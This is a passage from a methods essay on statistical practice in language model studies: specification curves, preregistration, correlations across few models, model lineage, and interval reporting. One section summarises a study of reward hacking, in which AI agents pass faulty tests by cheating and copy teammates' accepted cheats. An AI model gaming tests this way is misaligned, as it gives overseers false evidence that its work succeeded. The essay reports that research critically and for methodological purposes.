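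The gap between simulated supporters of the two parties had a consistent direction in 95 percent of specifications for two of the questions and in 83 percent for the third. Shuffled data gave a threshold of about 49 percent, so the gap was clearly real in the models. But a researcher who picked one specification at random for the third question would have had about a one in six chance of missing the gap or getting its direction wrong. On the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the gap was 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as among real voters.

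The framing accounted for 16 percent of the variance in answers to the gun control question, and the choice of model for 6.5 percent. On the other two questions, the model mattered most. Testing many models with a single prompt can therefore miss the larger source of variation. Shah and colleagues tested 13 models but used one template for requesting agreement, so their results do not show whether the correlations would hold under a different framing.

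A specification curve for their study could vary the closing question ("Don't you agree?" or "What do you think?"), the required reply format, the treatment of partial agreement and the decoding method. It would show how much r changes for each model and which choice changes it most. If 95 percent of specifications agree, the conclusion does not have a 95 percent chance of being true, because the specifications overlap and the researcher decides which ones count as defensible. Adding ten similar wordings that all favour the effect would raise the percentage without adding much evidence.

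### Preregistration

A preregistration is a dated plan that researchers file before collecting the data. For a persona study, it should specify the models, personas and prompts, the scoring rule, the unit of analysis, the direction of each test, the family of tests, and how the analysis will handle models that score at the ceiling. Shah and colleagues mention no preregistration, so readers can't tell whether the researchers chose the one-sided hypothesis and the six-test rule before seeing the results.

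Researchers often have to revise prompts several times before a model follows the instructions, so a fixed plan is awkward. Lin suggests registering the plan in two stages. The first stage covers how the researchers will develop and validate the prompts. They add the final protocol before running the main experiment and disclose the prompt versions they abandoned. They may still depart from the plan if they explain why and also report the analysis they originally planned.

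Preregistered tests still need a correction for multiple testing. *Generics in science communication* also gives its preregistration as a reason for not correcting, but 13 independent tests have a 49 percent chance of at least one false positive if no effect exists, even when they are announced in advance. Preregistration does fix the number of tests, so readers know which correction is appropriate.

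A registered plan is also harder to verify in this field than in a clinical trial, because anyone can run an open-weight model privately, choose the prompt that works and then register it. Researchers can guard against this by including models released after the registration date, since nobody outside the developer could have tried the prompts on them beforehand. They can also have a second team write the personas for the main experiment.

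## Correlating scores across a small set of models

To find out which kind of model shows an effect most strongly, researchers often give each model one score for size or ability and another for the behaviour, then correlate the two across models. Each model counts as one data point, however many replies its scores are based on. For example, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared 38 models' positions in a public ranking with how human-like their reasoning errors were, and found a rank correlation of 0.36. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked 28 models for long-range forecasts about simulated worlds in a strategy game. More capable models tended to forecast worse, with a rank correlation of −0.42.

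Shah and colleagues' table shows how much such a correlation can change when one or two models are dropped. We can use it to test whether the link between agreeableness and sycophancy grows with model size, though the test has only 12 data points. Without Qwen 3 0.6B, which is at the ceiling, the correlation between the logarithm of a model's size and its r for that link is −0.16. It becomes 0.24 if we also drop the largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, and −0.22 if we then drop the smallest remaining model, Gemma 3 1B.

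### The smallest r that can be significant

Solving the formula for t for r gives the weakest correlation that reaches p = 0.05 with n models:

smallest r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

Here t is the two-sided critical value with n − 2 degrees of freedom (2.57 for seven models). The last column below gives the approximate chance of a significant result if the true correlation is 0.30.

| Models | Smallest significant r | Chance of significance if the true r is 0.30 |
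|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 8% |
| 7 | 0.75 | 9% |
| 13 | 0.55 | 16% |
| 28 | 0.37 | 34% |
| 38 | 0.32 | 45% |

A correlation across seven models must be at least 0.75 in absolute value to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.30, every significant positive result is at least 2.5 times the true value.

Even with 38 models, the correlation of 0.36 for reasoning errors has an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.61, although the paper describes it as robust and suggestive of "a fundamental relationship". *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) is more cautious about its 15 models. It estimates a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation near zero, and considers this precise enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none. A standard error of that size would still be too large to distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from zero.

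### Ten correlations from seven models

In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how seven models cope with faulty instructions when they can ask the user for clarification. Another language model played the user in one of five decision-making styles: intuitive, rational, dependent, spontaneous or avoidant. For each pair of styles, the researchers correlated the seven models' accuracies. The r and p columns below come from their tables. The intervals were calculated with Fisher's formula for n = 7, the limits with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for ten tests, and the last column from the published accuracies.

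| Types of user | r | 95% interval | Printed p | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | r without Llama-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive, rational | 0.947 | 0.68 to 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.93 |
| Rational, spontaneous | 0.773 | 0.05 to 0.96 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.87 |
| Intuitive, dependent | 0.730 | −0.05 to 0.96 | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.69 |
| Intuitive, spontaneous | 0.702 | −0.11 to 0.95 | 0.074 | 0.020 | 0.91 |
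| Intuitive, avoidant | 0.696 | −0.12 to 0.95 | 0.079 | 0.025 | −0.12 |
| Dependent, spontaneous | 0.670 | −0.17 to 0.95 | 0.100 | 0.030 | 0.67 |
| Rational, dependent | 0.654 | −0.20 to 0.94 | 0.111 | 0.035 | 0.54 |
| Rational, avoidant | 0.618 | −0.25 to 0.94 | 0.140 | 0.040 | 0.07 |
| Dependent, avoidant | 0.440 | −0.47 to 0.90 | 0.315 | 0.045 | 0.08 |
| Spontaneous, avoidant | 0.138 | −0.69 to 0.81 | 0.766 | 0.050 | −0.08 |

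With only seven models, an r of 0.730 is compatible with no correlation, although it would usually count as strong. Only the first pair meets its Benjamini-Hochberg limit. Bao and colleagues say they applied this correction, but the printed p-values are within 0.01 of those from uncorrected tests. The corrected p-value for the second pair would be about 0.16, not 0.041.

The main text relies only on the pair whose correlation remains significant after correction. It reports r = 0.947 with p < 0.01 (about 0.012 after correction) and suggests that agents handle honest, cooperative users consistently, whatever the users' style. An appendix adds that models are "equally proficient" with intuitive and rational users. The correlation can't establish this, because r would still be 0.947 if every model scored 20 points lower with rational users. The average accuracies, 69.8 and 67.3 percent, are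 better evidence.

In the appendix, Bao and colleagues also call the spontaneous and avoidant profiles "orthogonal", meaning unrelated, because their r is only 0.138. But the confidence interval reaches 0.81, so a sample of seven models can't rule out a strong relationship. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small and say that more models are needed to confirm pairs such as rational and spontaneous.

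### How very weak models raise r

When Llama-4 is removed, most of the correlations in the table barely weaken, and two strengthen, but the four that involve the avoidant user fall to around zero. Llama-4 scored 42 percent with that user, while the other six models scored between 54 and 62 percent. One weak model therefore produced nearly all of the 0.696 correlation between intuitive and avoidant users, much as a few outlying translation systems did for the metrics described earlier. The remaining six models are too few, and their scores too close together, to show whether a relationship exists among stronger models.

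Researchers who want to cover a wide range of ability often include some very weak models on purpose. This can raise r in two ways. In one, the same straight line holds everywhere. Suppose ability and some behaviour correlate at 0.30 among similar models, and adding weaker ones makes the standard deviation of ability k times as large. If the slope and the scatter around the line stay the same, the new correlation is

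r(wide) = k × r / √( 1 + (k² − 1) × r² )

With k = 3, r rises from 0.30 to 0.69. The relationship is real and equally steep in both samples, but the larger r does not indicate how well ability predicts the behaviour among similar models.

In the other case, ability and the behaviour are unrelated among the similar models. If there are ten such models, all capable, and three more that score four standard deviations lower on both measures, the formula used earlier for villain personas gives an r of about 0.74 across the 13 models, well above the 0.55 needed for significance. That correlation would not help a company choose between two of the capable models.

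A narrow range of scores can lower r and hide a real relationship, but a missing correlation can have other causes. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found an r of 0.72 between a coding test and a science test across 34 models. It attributes the missing correlation among the five models from before 2025 to their narrow range of coding scores. But those scores spanned 32 points, compared with 39 for the 29 later models. The small number of older models is at least as good an explanation, since with five models r must reach 0.88 to be significant.

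The range of scores in a set of models is often confounded with the models' ages. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares a measure of redundancy inside 16 models with their benchmark scores. It acknowledges that the result for one benchmark partly reflects the gap between the old Pythia models and modern ones, and does not use the comparison as evidence for its measure. Old and new models differ in training data and methods as well as in ability, so a correlation that depends on the gap between them could come from any of these differences.

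### Models with a common ancestor

Developers routinely make new models by fine-tuning old ones (training them further), so the models in a correlation may not be separate observations. Ten fine-tunes of one base model may give ten similar pairs of scores, and therefore little more information than one pair. Anthropologists face the same problem when they compare societies, and call it Galton's problem. In the 1880s, the anthropologist Edward Tylor found that certain marriage customs tended to occur together across several hundred societies. The statistician Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have inherited or copied their customs from a common source.

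Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, showed how to detect such relationships from the models' parameters. Two networks trained from separate random starting points have their internal units in unrelated orders, whereas a fine-tuned model mostly keeps its ancestor's order. The test matches each unit in one model to the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the two orders agree. The researchers tried it on 21 public models that shared the 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture and came from only six models trained from scratch. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 shared an ancestor, and the test identified all of them.

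Models of different sizes can also be related. Zhu and colleagues traced layers of Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B, which its developer had pruned to make the smaller model. Passing the test shows only that two models were initialized separately. They may still have been trained on the same data, or one may have been trained on the other's replies.

An earlier paper, *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024), reconstructed family trees of models from their replies alone. It treated the opening of a text as a gene and each model's continuation as a variant of that gene. Each model continued 128 openings 32 times each, and *PhyloLM* compared the first four characters of the continuations using a measure of genetic distance. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the resulting trees largely recovered the known families.

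Yax and colleagues then used the distances to predict benchmark scores, fitting the prediction on all families but one and testing it on the family left out. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.68 on average, and at 0.64 within families, though some families had very few models. Similarity between models therefore accounted for about half of the variation in their scores. The prediction worked for families it had not been fitted on, so models from different families have things in common that sorting by family misses.

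More recent studies also find that models make correlated errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers to judge whether a claim was true from the internal activity of 15 models. With one type of classifier, errors correlated at 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports correlations of 0.67 and 0.53, respectively, among 17 models that answer questions about images, and estimates that the 17 provide as much information as 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company or were more accurate.

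A "lineage effect" can rest on a single pair of models. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) measured how 100 adjectives in a prompt affected the accuracy of five models. The adjectives' effects correlated at 0.44 between o3 and gpt-4o-mini, both from OpenAI, and were close to uncorrelated in the other pairs. But this was the only pair from the same developer, so the study can't separate lineage from anything else those two models share.

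It would be wrong to conclude that 17 models count as three points in a correlation. The figure of three concerns voting. If every model fails on the same difficult questions, all their scores fall by a similar amount and r stays the same. Ancestry matters for r when relatives resemble each other on both scores. With families of m models each and no true correlation, the variance of r is inflated by approximately

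1 + (m − 1) × ICC(x) × ICC(y)

where the clusters are families. Suppose 21 models form seven families of three, and 80 percent of the variance in both scores lies between families. The design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.64 = 2.28, so the 21 models are worth about nine. The smallest significant r rises from 0.43 to 0.67. If relatives differ as much as strangers on either score, one of the intraclass correlations is zero and nothing is lost.

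### 703 pairs from 38 models

Some studies correlate properties of pairs of models, which makes the sample look much larger than the number of models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models, which form 38 × 37 / 2 = 703 pairs. They used a compression program to measure how much structure two models' replies to the same prompts shared, then tested whether pairs that shared less gave the same wrong answers less often. The correlation averaged −0.216 over ten benchmarks, after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning.

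If the 703 pairs were independent, any correlation stronger than about 0.07 would be significant. But each model belongs to 37 pairs, so one model with an unusual style shifts 37 points. Tieman and Markou therefore used a cluster bootstrap, which resamples models instead of pairs and rebuilds the pairs from the models drawn. On average a resample contains about 24 different models, and omitting a model removes all 37 of its pairs. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but with 2,000 resamples for each benchmark, the interval excluded zero on only four.

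Their interval for the average, −0.309 to −0.122, reflects only the spread of results across the ten benchmarks, all of which used the same 38 models. It therefore describes what to expect from new benchmarks with these models. A claim about new models would also have to account for the variation between models. Because the 38 models came from only 20 providers, resampling whole providers would be a stricter test.

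### Taking families into account

The simplest remedy is to keep one model per family or average each family's scores. Researchers need to fix the rule in advance, for example "the newest model of each family", because choosing models after seeing the scores could produce almost any correlation. Merrill and colleagues repeated their analysis with one model per release lineage, and the negative correlation persisted. Both methods shrink the sample, so r must be larger to reach significance.

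Another option is to keep all the models and allow for family effects by subtracting each family's means, as with persona types. This works only if several families have at least two members. In Shah and colleagues' study, only the developer of Qwen has two models, so the method would leave a single pair. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) had more data. It fitted a mixed-effects model to 17 language models and found that the property it studied differed clearly between families but showed no reliable trend with size.

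Linguists have used family effects for longer, since related languages raise the same problem. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes two weaknesses of family effects, which ignore branches within a family and assume that members are equally alike in every family. Linguists increasingly use methods that account for the whole family tree. The trees or distances from Yax and colleagues' method could be used in the same way for language models, although the result would then depend on the choice of text openings.

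Leaving out one family at a time is a useful but weak check. *DV-Lens* (2026) correlated six measures of model complexity with benchmark scores across 48 models from 17 families. The correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.90, and all stayed positive whichever family was left out, so their sign doesn't depend on any single family. Resampling families would also widen the confidence interval, which this check doesn't do.

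For claims about size, comparing models within a family is often more convincing, because data and architecture stay roughly the same, but few families come in many sizes. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) found an r of 0.89 between size and similarity to brain activity in six Qwen2.5 models, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.99. As the paper notes, this result depends heavily on the two largest models, because they have 32 and 72 billion parameters and the other four have under 10 billion.

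Researchers can combine such comparisons by estimating the trend in each family and treating each family as one data point. If the behaviour increases with size in all six of six families, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.03; with five of five, it gives p = 0.06. Pooling the models can hide opposite patterns. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested whether eight models give up a correct answer more readily after emotional pushback or after simple disagreement. No Qwen model was more sensitive to emotional pushback, but both of the larger Llama models were. These results suggest that the two families differ, but comparing only two families can't show which of their features cause the difference.

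A detailed comparison of two models can also be more informative than a weak correlation across 28. Merrill and colleagues gave the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 the same 100 simulated epidemics to forecast. The unit of analysis is the epidemic, so the sample size is 100. They found that larger size and the training that turns a base model into an assistant each made forecasts worse when growth suddenly reversed. This is good evidence about Llama 3.1, and a test of ten OpenAI models (p = 0.008) makes it less likely that the pattern is limited to one model family.

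It is usually better to add model families to a study than to test the same ones in more detail. *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (2026) simulated a study with two systems per family, in which the two shared half of the variance in their traits. The chance of detecting a moderate improvement in prediction rose from 51 percent with eight families to 74 percent with twelve. The chance of detecting a small improvement was only 36 percent even with twelve.

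If there are only five or seven unrelated models, it may be best to describe them without a significance test. A scatter plot with every model named, next to a table of the scores, shows readers all the data. The researcher can report r as a summary of those points, as long as they write "in these seven models" and do not claim that capable models in general behave this way.

### When the tested models are all that matter

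One objection to this is that the models are not a sample. A team may have tested every model its company could buy, or every leading model on the market. If nobody cares about other models, there is no wider population to generalise to, and no need for a standard error for new models.

A purely descriptive claim about the models tested doesn't need a confidence interval. If Bao and colleagues' seven models were the only ones of interest, the 0.947 would describe how closely their accuracies were correlated, and the interval of 0.68 to 0.99 would be irrelevant. Statisticians can also correct the standard error when a study covers part of a finite population. If only 20 models matter and the researcher tests 13 of them, chosen at random, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − 13/20) = 0.59.

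Most papers go beyond describing the models they tested and make claims about other models. A claim that more capable models forecast worse is a prediction about the next capable model, and a claim that size causes a behaviour is about what would happen if a developer trained a larger version. New models replace old ones within months, so a correlation that holds only for the models tested is soon of little use to someone choosing a model.

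Even when a study includes every model of interest, r is still uncertain because it depends on which tasks were used. Bao and colleagues' benchmark has 350 tasks, and a different 350 would give each model a somewhat different accuracy and change r. A researcher who treats the models as fixed should therefore resample the tasks, keep all seven models in every resample, and state that the resulting interval applies to these models on new tasks.

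## Reporting the effect and its uncertainty

Resampling tasks and resampling models give different intervals for the same r, so readers need to know which interval a paper reports. They also need the size of the effect in units they can easily interpret, and the results for models in which the effect was absent or reversed. Researchers have nearly all of these numbers when they write the paper, but an abstract that gives only the largest r and d omits them.

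### What goes in the results table

The table below shows how the study of agreeableness and sycophancy could report its main results, using the averages that Shah and colleagues published. The intervals for single models are calculated from the published t-values, assuming that the 275 personas are independent and the prompts are fixed. The last two rows summarise the 12 models without a ceiling effect.

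| Model | No persona (%) | Less agreeable half (%) | More agreeable half (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 100 | 100.0 | 100.0 | Ceiling |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37 | 61.6 | 56.7 | −4.8 (−8.2 to −1.4) |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 17 | 1.4 | 5.9 | 4.5 (3.5 to 5.5) |
| LFM2 2.6B | 32 | 14.4 | 20.9 | 6.5 (4.8 to 8.2) |
| SmolLM3 3B | 41 | 14.6 | 19.8 | 5.2 (2.5 to 7.9) |
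| Phi-4 Mini (3.8B) | 36 | 10.5 | 17.2 | 6.7 (4.4 to 9.0) |
| Yi 6B Chat | 51 | 53.8 | 53.8 | 0.0 (about −2 to 2) |
| Mistral 7B | 46 | 24.6 | 32.8 | 8.2 (5.3 to 11.1) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 3.2 | 9.0 | 5.8 (4.8 to 6.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 4.4 (2.5 to 6.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 1.0 | 9.1 | 8.1 (6.4 to 9.8) |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 48 | 39.4 | 41.8 | 2.4 (1.2 to 3.6) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 39 | 41.0 | 39.5 | −1.5 (−2.1 to −0.9) |
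| Mean of 12 models | | | | 3.8 (1.2 to 6.4) |
| Prediction for a new model | | | | −5 to 13 |

Readers need both rates as well as the difference, because an 8-point rise is a ninefold increase for Llama but an increase of only a third for Mistral.

Models with reversed effects or ceilings belong in the same table as the others. For Qwen 3 0.6B, the word "ceiling" is more informative than a difference of 0.0, which looks like evidence of no effect. Listing models by size or name is also better than sorting them by effect. A list sorted by effect looks like a ranking, and the intervals for Mistral, Llama, Phi-4 Mini and LFM2 overlap so much that new personas could easily change their order.

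If the table includes r, it should also give an interval for r. If it includes d, a note should state which standard deviation was used to standardise the difference. The notes should also give the unit of analysis and the number of models, personas, prompts and samples of each reply.

The notes should also give the number of dropped replies. If the scoring program drops 5 percent of a persona's replies because they ignore the required format, and 10 percent of the rest side with the user, the persona's true rate could be anywhere from 9.5 to 14.5 percent. That range is as wide as many of the differences in the table. The risk of bias is greatest if disagreeable characters break the format more often than agreeable ones.

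### Rewriting an abstract

Here is an invented abstract for a study with the results above:

> Agreeable personas make small language models sycophantic. We analysed more than 17 million replies. Effects reached r = 0.87 and d = 2.3 in 9 of 13 models. Developers should avoid agreeable personas.

The first sentence makes a causal claim. To support it, the researchers would have to rewrite the same personas to be more agreeable and measure the change. It also treats all agreement as sycophancy. A statement of the question needs no further data:

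> We tested whether small language models side with users more often when they play more agreeable characters.

The 17 million replies in the second sentence are real, but the number suggests far more evidence than 275 personas provide. The replacement requires the sample size at each level:

> Thirteen open-weight models each played 275 personas and answered the same 4,950 opinion prompts once per persona. We averaged each persona's replies and compared the personas.

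Read literally, the third sentence means that nine models reached both values. Only Llama had an r of 0.87, and the largest d in the published tables is OLMo's 1.28. The replacement needs both rates for every model and a standard error for every difference:

> In nine models, the more agreeable half of the personas sided with the user 2 to 8 percentage points more often than the less agreeable half. Two models showed the reverse (by 1.5 and 4.8 points), one showed no difference, and one agreed with everything. Across the 12 models without a ceiling effect, the mean difference was 3.8 points (95% interval 1.2 to 6.4), and the difference in a similar new model could plausibly be anywhere from −5 to 13 points.

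The new version leaves out r and d. If a journal requires them, the researchers can report the full ranges, −0.48 to 0.87 for r and −0.60 to 1.28 for d, and add that d uses the standard deviation of persona averages.

The advice in the last sentence could backfire. A developer who followed it by removing an agreeable persona and using none would, on average, get more agreement from all nine models. Researchers can see this only if they also ran the prompts without a persona:

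In all nine models with a positive effect, even the more agreeable personas sided with the user less often, on average, than the model did without a persona. None of the intervals accounts for how the effect might vary with other prompts.

The new abstract is about 150 words long, shorter than the one Shah and colleagues published. When there is room for only one sentence, as in a talk or press release, the nine positive differences and the two reversals matter most.

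### Standard errors as error bars

Many charts of AI results have error bars of one standard error on either side of the mean. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that such bars contain the true value only about 68 percent of the time, although viewers treat them as almost certain to contain it. In a large sample, a 95 percent interval is about twice as wide.

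Arawjo found that AI companies often plot standard errors or leave their error bars unlabelled. Google DeepMind reported accuracy plus or minus a standard error, and Scale AI gave a plus-or-minus figure without explaining it. Anthropic said its bars came from bootstrap sampling within problems, which could mean a standard error or a confidence interval. This sampling also keeps the problems fixed, so the bars don't show how much the result might vary on new problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, produced the only report Arawjo found with 95 percent intervals.

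Even correctly labelled error bars are a poor way to judge a difference. If two models have independent, equally precise scores and their one-standard-error bars just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16. If their 95 percent intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, so these intervals can overlap noticeably even when the difference is significant at the 0.05 level. When both models answered the same prompts, separate bars are even less useful because they ignore the pairing. Researchers should therefore print or plot the interval for the difference.

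Arawjo also suggests replacing error bars with gradient plots, in which the colour fades beyond the 95 percent interval. In experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014), viewers drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots than from bar charts with error bars.

### Small samples and rates near 0 or 100 percent

The usual 95 percent interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that the mean is close to normally distributed, which the central limit theorem justifies when there are many independent observations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using this interval for language model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

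If a model sides with the user in 20 out of 20 independent trials, the estimated rate p is 1, so the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero and the interval contains only 100 percent. But a model with a true rate of 90 percent would also agree in all 20 trials about 12 percent of the time.

The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, avoids this problem. It contains every true rate that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject, using the standard error implied by that rate instead of the estimated one:

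( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here z is 1.96. For 20 out of 20, the centre is 0.919 and the half-width is 0.081, so the interval runs from 84 to 100 percent.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each rate was before the test. If all rates were equally plausible, the updated distribution is a beta with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures, here Beta(21, 1). Its middle 95 percent runs from 83.9 to 99.9 percent. This range is almost the same as Wilson's, but given the prior, a researcher can say that the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being in it.

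Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods by simulation. They drew 100 true rates uniformly from 0 to 1 and generated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100). The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should even in very small samples, while the normal and bootstrap intervals missed it far too often. The simulation favoured the Bayesian method because its prior matched the distribution of the true rates. With other priors, it generally still did at least as well as the normal interval.

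"A few hundred" is only a rough limit, and rates near 0 or 100 percent require more data. If the true rate is 1 percent, as for Llama's less agreeable half, the normal interval from 100 independent replies contains it only 63 percent of the time, mainly because 37 percent of such samples contain no agreement. With 300 replies, this rises to about 80 percent. The Wilson interval contains the true rate 92 percent of the time with 100 replies and 97 percent with 300.

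Differences between small samples also need care. If one condition gives 20 agreements in 20 trials and a second gives 17 in 20 separate trials, the normal formula gives an interval of −1 to 31 points for the difference of 15 points. Robert Newcombe's 1998 method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives −4 to 36.

The Wilson interval still assumes independent trials. If the 20 trials were five replies to each of four prompts, and replies to the same prompt always matched, there would be only four independent observations and the interval would run from 51 to 100 percent. Nobody can estimate the intraclass correlation from 20 identical scores, so we can't tell from the data which interval is right. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered samples, even clustered standard errors gave poor intervals, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters worked at every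 sample size.

Repeated runs can also vary more than the Wilson formula accounts for. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek report that this is common in language model evaluations, especially with AI agents.

In a persona study, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals suit the rate for a single persona or a small pilot. If the personas are split into two halves with more than 130 independent personas in each, the usual interval is generally adequate for the difference between the halves, unless a few extreme personas dominate the result.

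### Plain percentages in a study of cheating agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how clear plain percentages can be. In 17 preregistered experiments, AI agents worked on programming problems that included one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Many agents could see what their teammates had submitted.

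In one experiment, Vaid planted a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. This raised the share of agents that cheated from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. In another experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and never cheated.

The pooled odds ratio is harder to interpret. Vaid's main analysis gives 119 and a second analysis gives 63 for the same large increase. The second analysis also excludes any model that never cheated in either condition, a rule Vaid set before pooling the results. This removes Claude Opus 5.5, the clearest exception to the effect.

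Vaid handles clustering well in the main tests but not in the charts. Most conditions had 84 agents, with six attempting each of 14 problems. The tests compare conditions within each problem, and the pooled model lets the overall level of cheating differ between problems. Neither allows the effect itself to vary between problems, so the results apply most directly to the problems tested. The charts show Wilson intervals that treat agents as independent. For Claude's 0 out of 84, that interval runs from 0 to 4 percent. If attempts at the same problem always had the same outcome, it would run from 0 to 22 percent.

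Dependence is strongest in the experiment with 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. According to the abstract, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. No agent cheated on the second problem, according to the results section, so the evidence that cheating spreads through networks comes from a single programming problem.

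The study's total of 20,111 agents counts an agent once per round in experiments with several rounds, as Vaid states in the methods. Two experiments account for 7,691 of these repeat counts, so the study had at most 12,420 different agents.

### How often papers report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo writes that only 16 percent conducted any statistical tests, but the share may be lower, because the review's figure would also count papers that reported error bars without a test.

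The papers appeared at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced 46,114 articles to 2,189, a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts selected and read the final 445. A second reviewer read 46 of these. Agreement between reviewers averaged 0.52 across all questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so reviewers' coding errors may affect the 16 percent figure more than sampling error does.

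The figure does not show how many papers used a suitable method, because a test that treated thousands of dependent replies as independent would presumably count too. Persona studies often borrow their tests from psychology, so their weakness may instead be missing intervals, as in Shah and colleagues' study.

### What current guidance asks for

Lin lists the minimum to report at each stage of a study. For the analysis, this includes the unit of analysis, the number of clusters, the intraclass correlation, the stopping rule and how multiple tests were handled. The stopping rule can be a target precision. For example, researchers might repeat a questionnaire until the 95 percent interval for the mean extends no more than 0.2 points either way on a five-point scale.

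Lin also asks for the exact model version, the settings, the date, the prompts and the raw replies. The date matters because companies sometimes update a commercial model without changing its name. Other researchers can use the raw replies to check the scoring program. Lin warns that low variation between replies can inflate significance, but the list has no item for the standardiser of d.

Bean and colleagues give benchmark designers a shorter checklist, which includes justifying the sample size, reporting uncertainty for all main scores and validating any program that extracts answers from replies. They don't expect every study to meet every item, and suggest explaining any omissions in an appendix.

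In *New Report*, a summary of the report by Keller and colleagues, NIST asks researchers to state their assumptions and whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. When NIST compared intervals for 22 models, the ordinary formula, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. A small team with independent prompts can therefore use the ordinary formula for a claim about new prompts if it first averages repeated replies to each prompt.

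A second NIST document, on automated benchmark evaluations, was a draft open for comment until 31 March 2026. According to Executive Gov, a news site about the US government, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalising too far from benchmark scores. Researchers can put either intervals or standard errors in a table if they label them, since readers can roughly convert one into the other when the sample is large.

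*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 review for the machine learning conference ICLR, argues that researchers already have suitable statistical tools but use them unevenly. It also lists sources of variation that a study may miss, including randomness in an agent's environment and differences in computer hardware.

### What small teams should report first

Most of the items on these lists take little extra work, even for a team of two. In Shah and colleagues' study, running the prompts without personas took 64,350 queries, compared with 17.7 million with personas. Retesting one model with 50 new personas would have added 1.4 percent to the total number of queries, and splitting the existing prompts between two wordings would have added none. Checking the scoring program by hand takes longer, but at a minute per reply, one person can score 300 replies in five hours.

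The most important thing to report is the pair of rates for each model, with an interval for the difference between them. The sample size at each level and a statement of what the interval covers are next in importance, even if the interval covers only the prompts tested.

The third priority is to publish the scores, so that others can do the analyses the team had no time for. In this case, a file with both scores for every persona and model would have only 3,575 rows, and anyone could use it to draw the scatter plots, recalculate d or remove the extreme personas. Studying the variation between prompts requires the score of every reply, but each score has only four possible values, including "dropped", so all 17.7 million would fit in 5 megabytes. Shah and colleagues say they have put results for each of the 33 prompt categories online, which should allow a rough check.

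A team can leave mixed models and specification curves to a follow-up study if it makes the scores public. If it wants to present its result as confirmed, it should give higher priority to preregistration and a second set of personas.

### A checklist for reviewers

None of the signs below proves that a result is wrong, but each is a reason to ask for more information.

| Sign in the paper | Possible fault | What to ask for |
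|---|---|---|
| The abstract gives only a maximum, with words such as "up to" or "reached" | The researchers selected the most favourable model | Every model's result, the mean and the prediction interval |
| A number in the abstract is missing from the tables | A mistake or an outdated result | The calculation behind the number |
| The sample size is in the thousands, but there are only a few dozen prompts or personas | The tests treat dependent replies as independent | The unit of analysis, the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation |
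| d is large, but the rates differ by only a few points | Averaging or uniform replies made the denominator small | Both rates and the standardiser |
| r is high, but d from a median split is much lower than r predicts | A few personas carry the correlation, or scores bunch at one end | A scatter plot and r within persona types |
| The paper reports "no effect" next to a one-sided p-value close to 1 | The effect goes in the opposite direction | A two-sided test and an interval |
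| A rate of 0 or 100 percent has an interval of zero width | The researchers used the normal formula | A Wilson or Bayesian interval |
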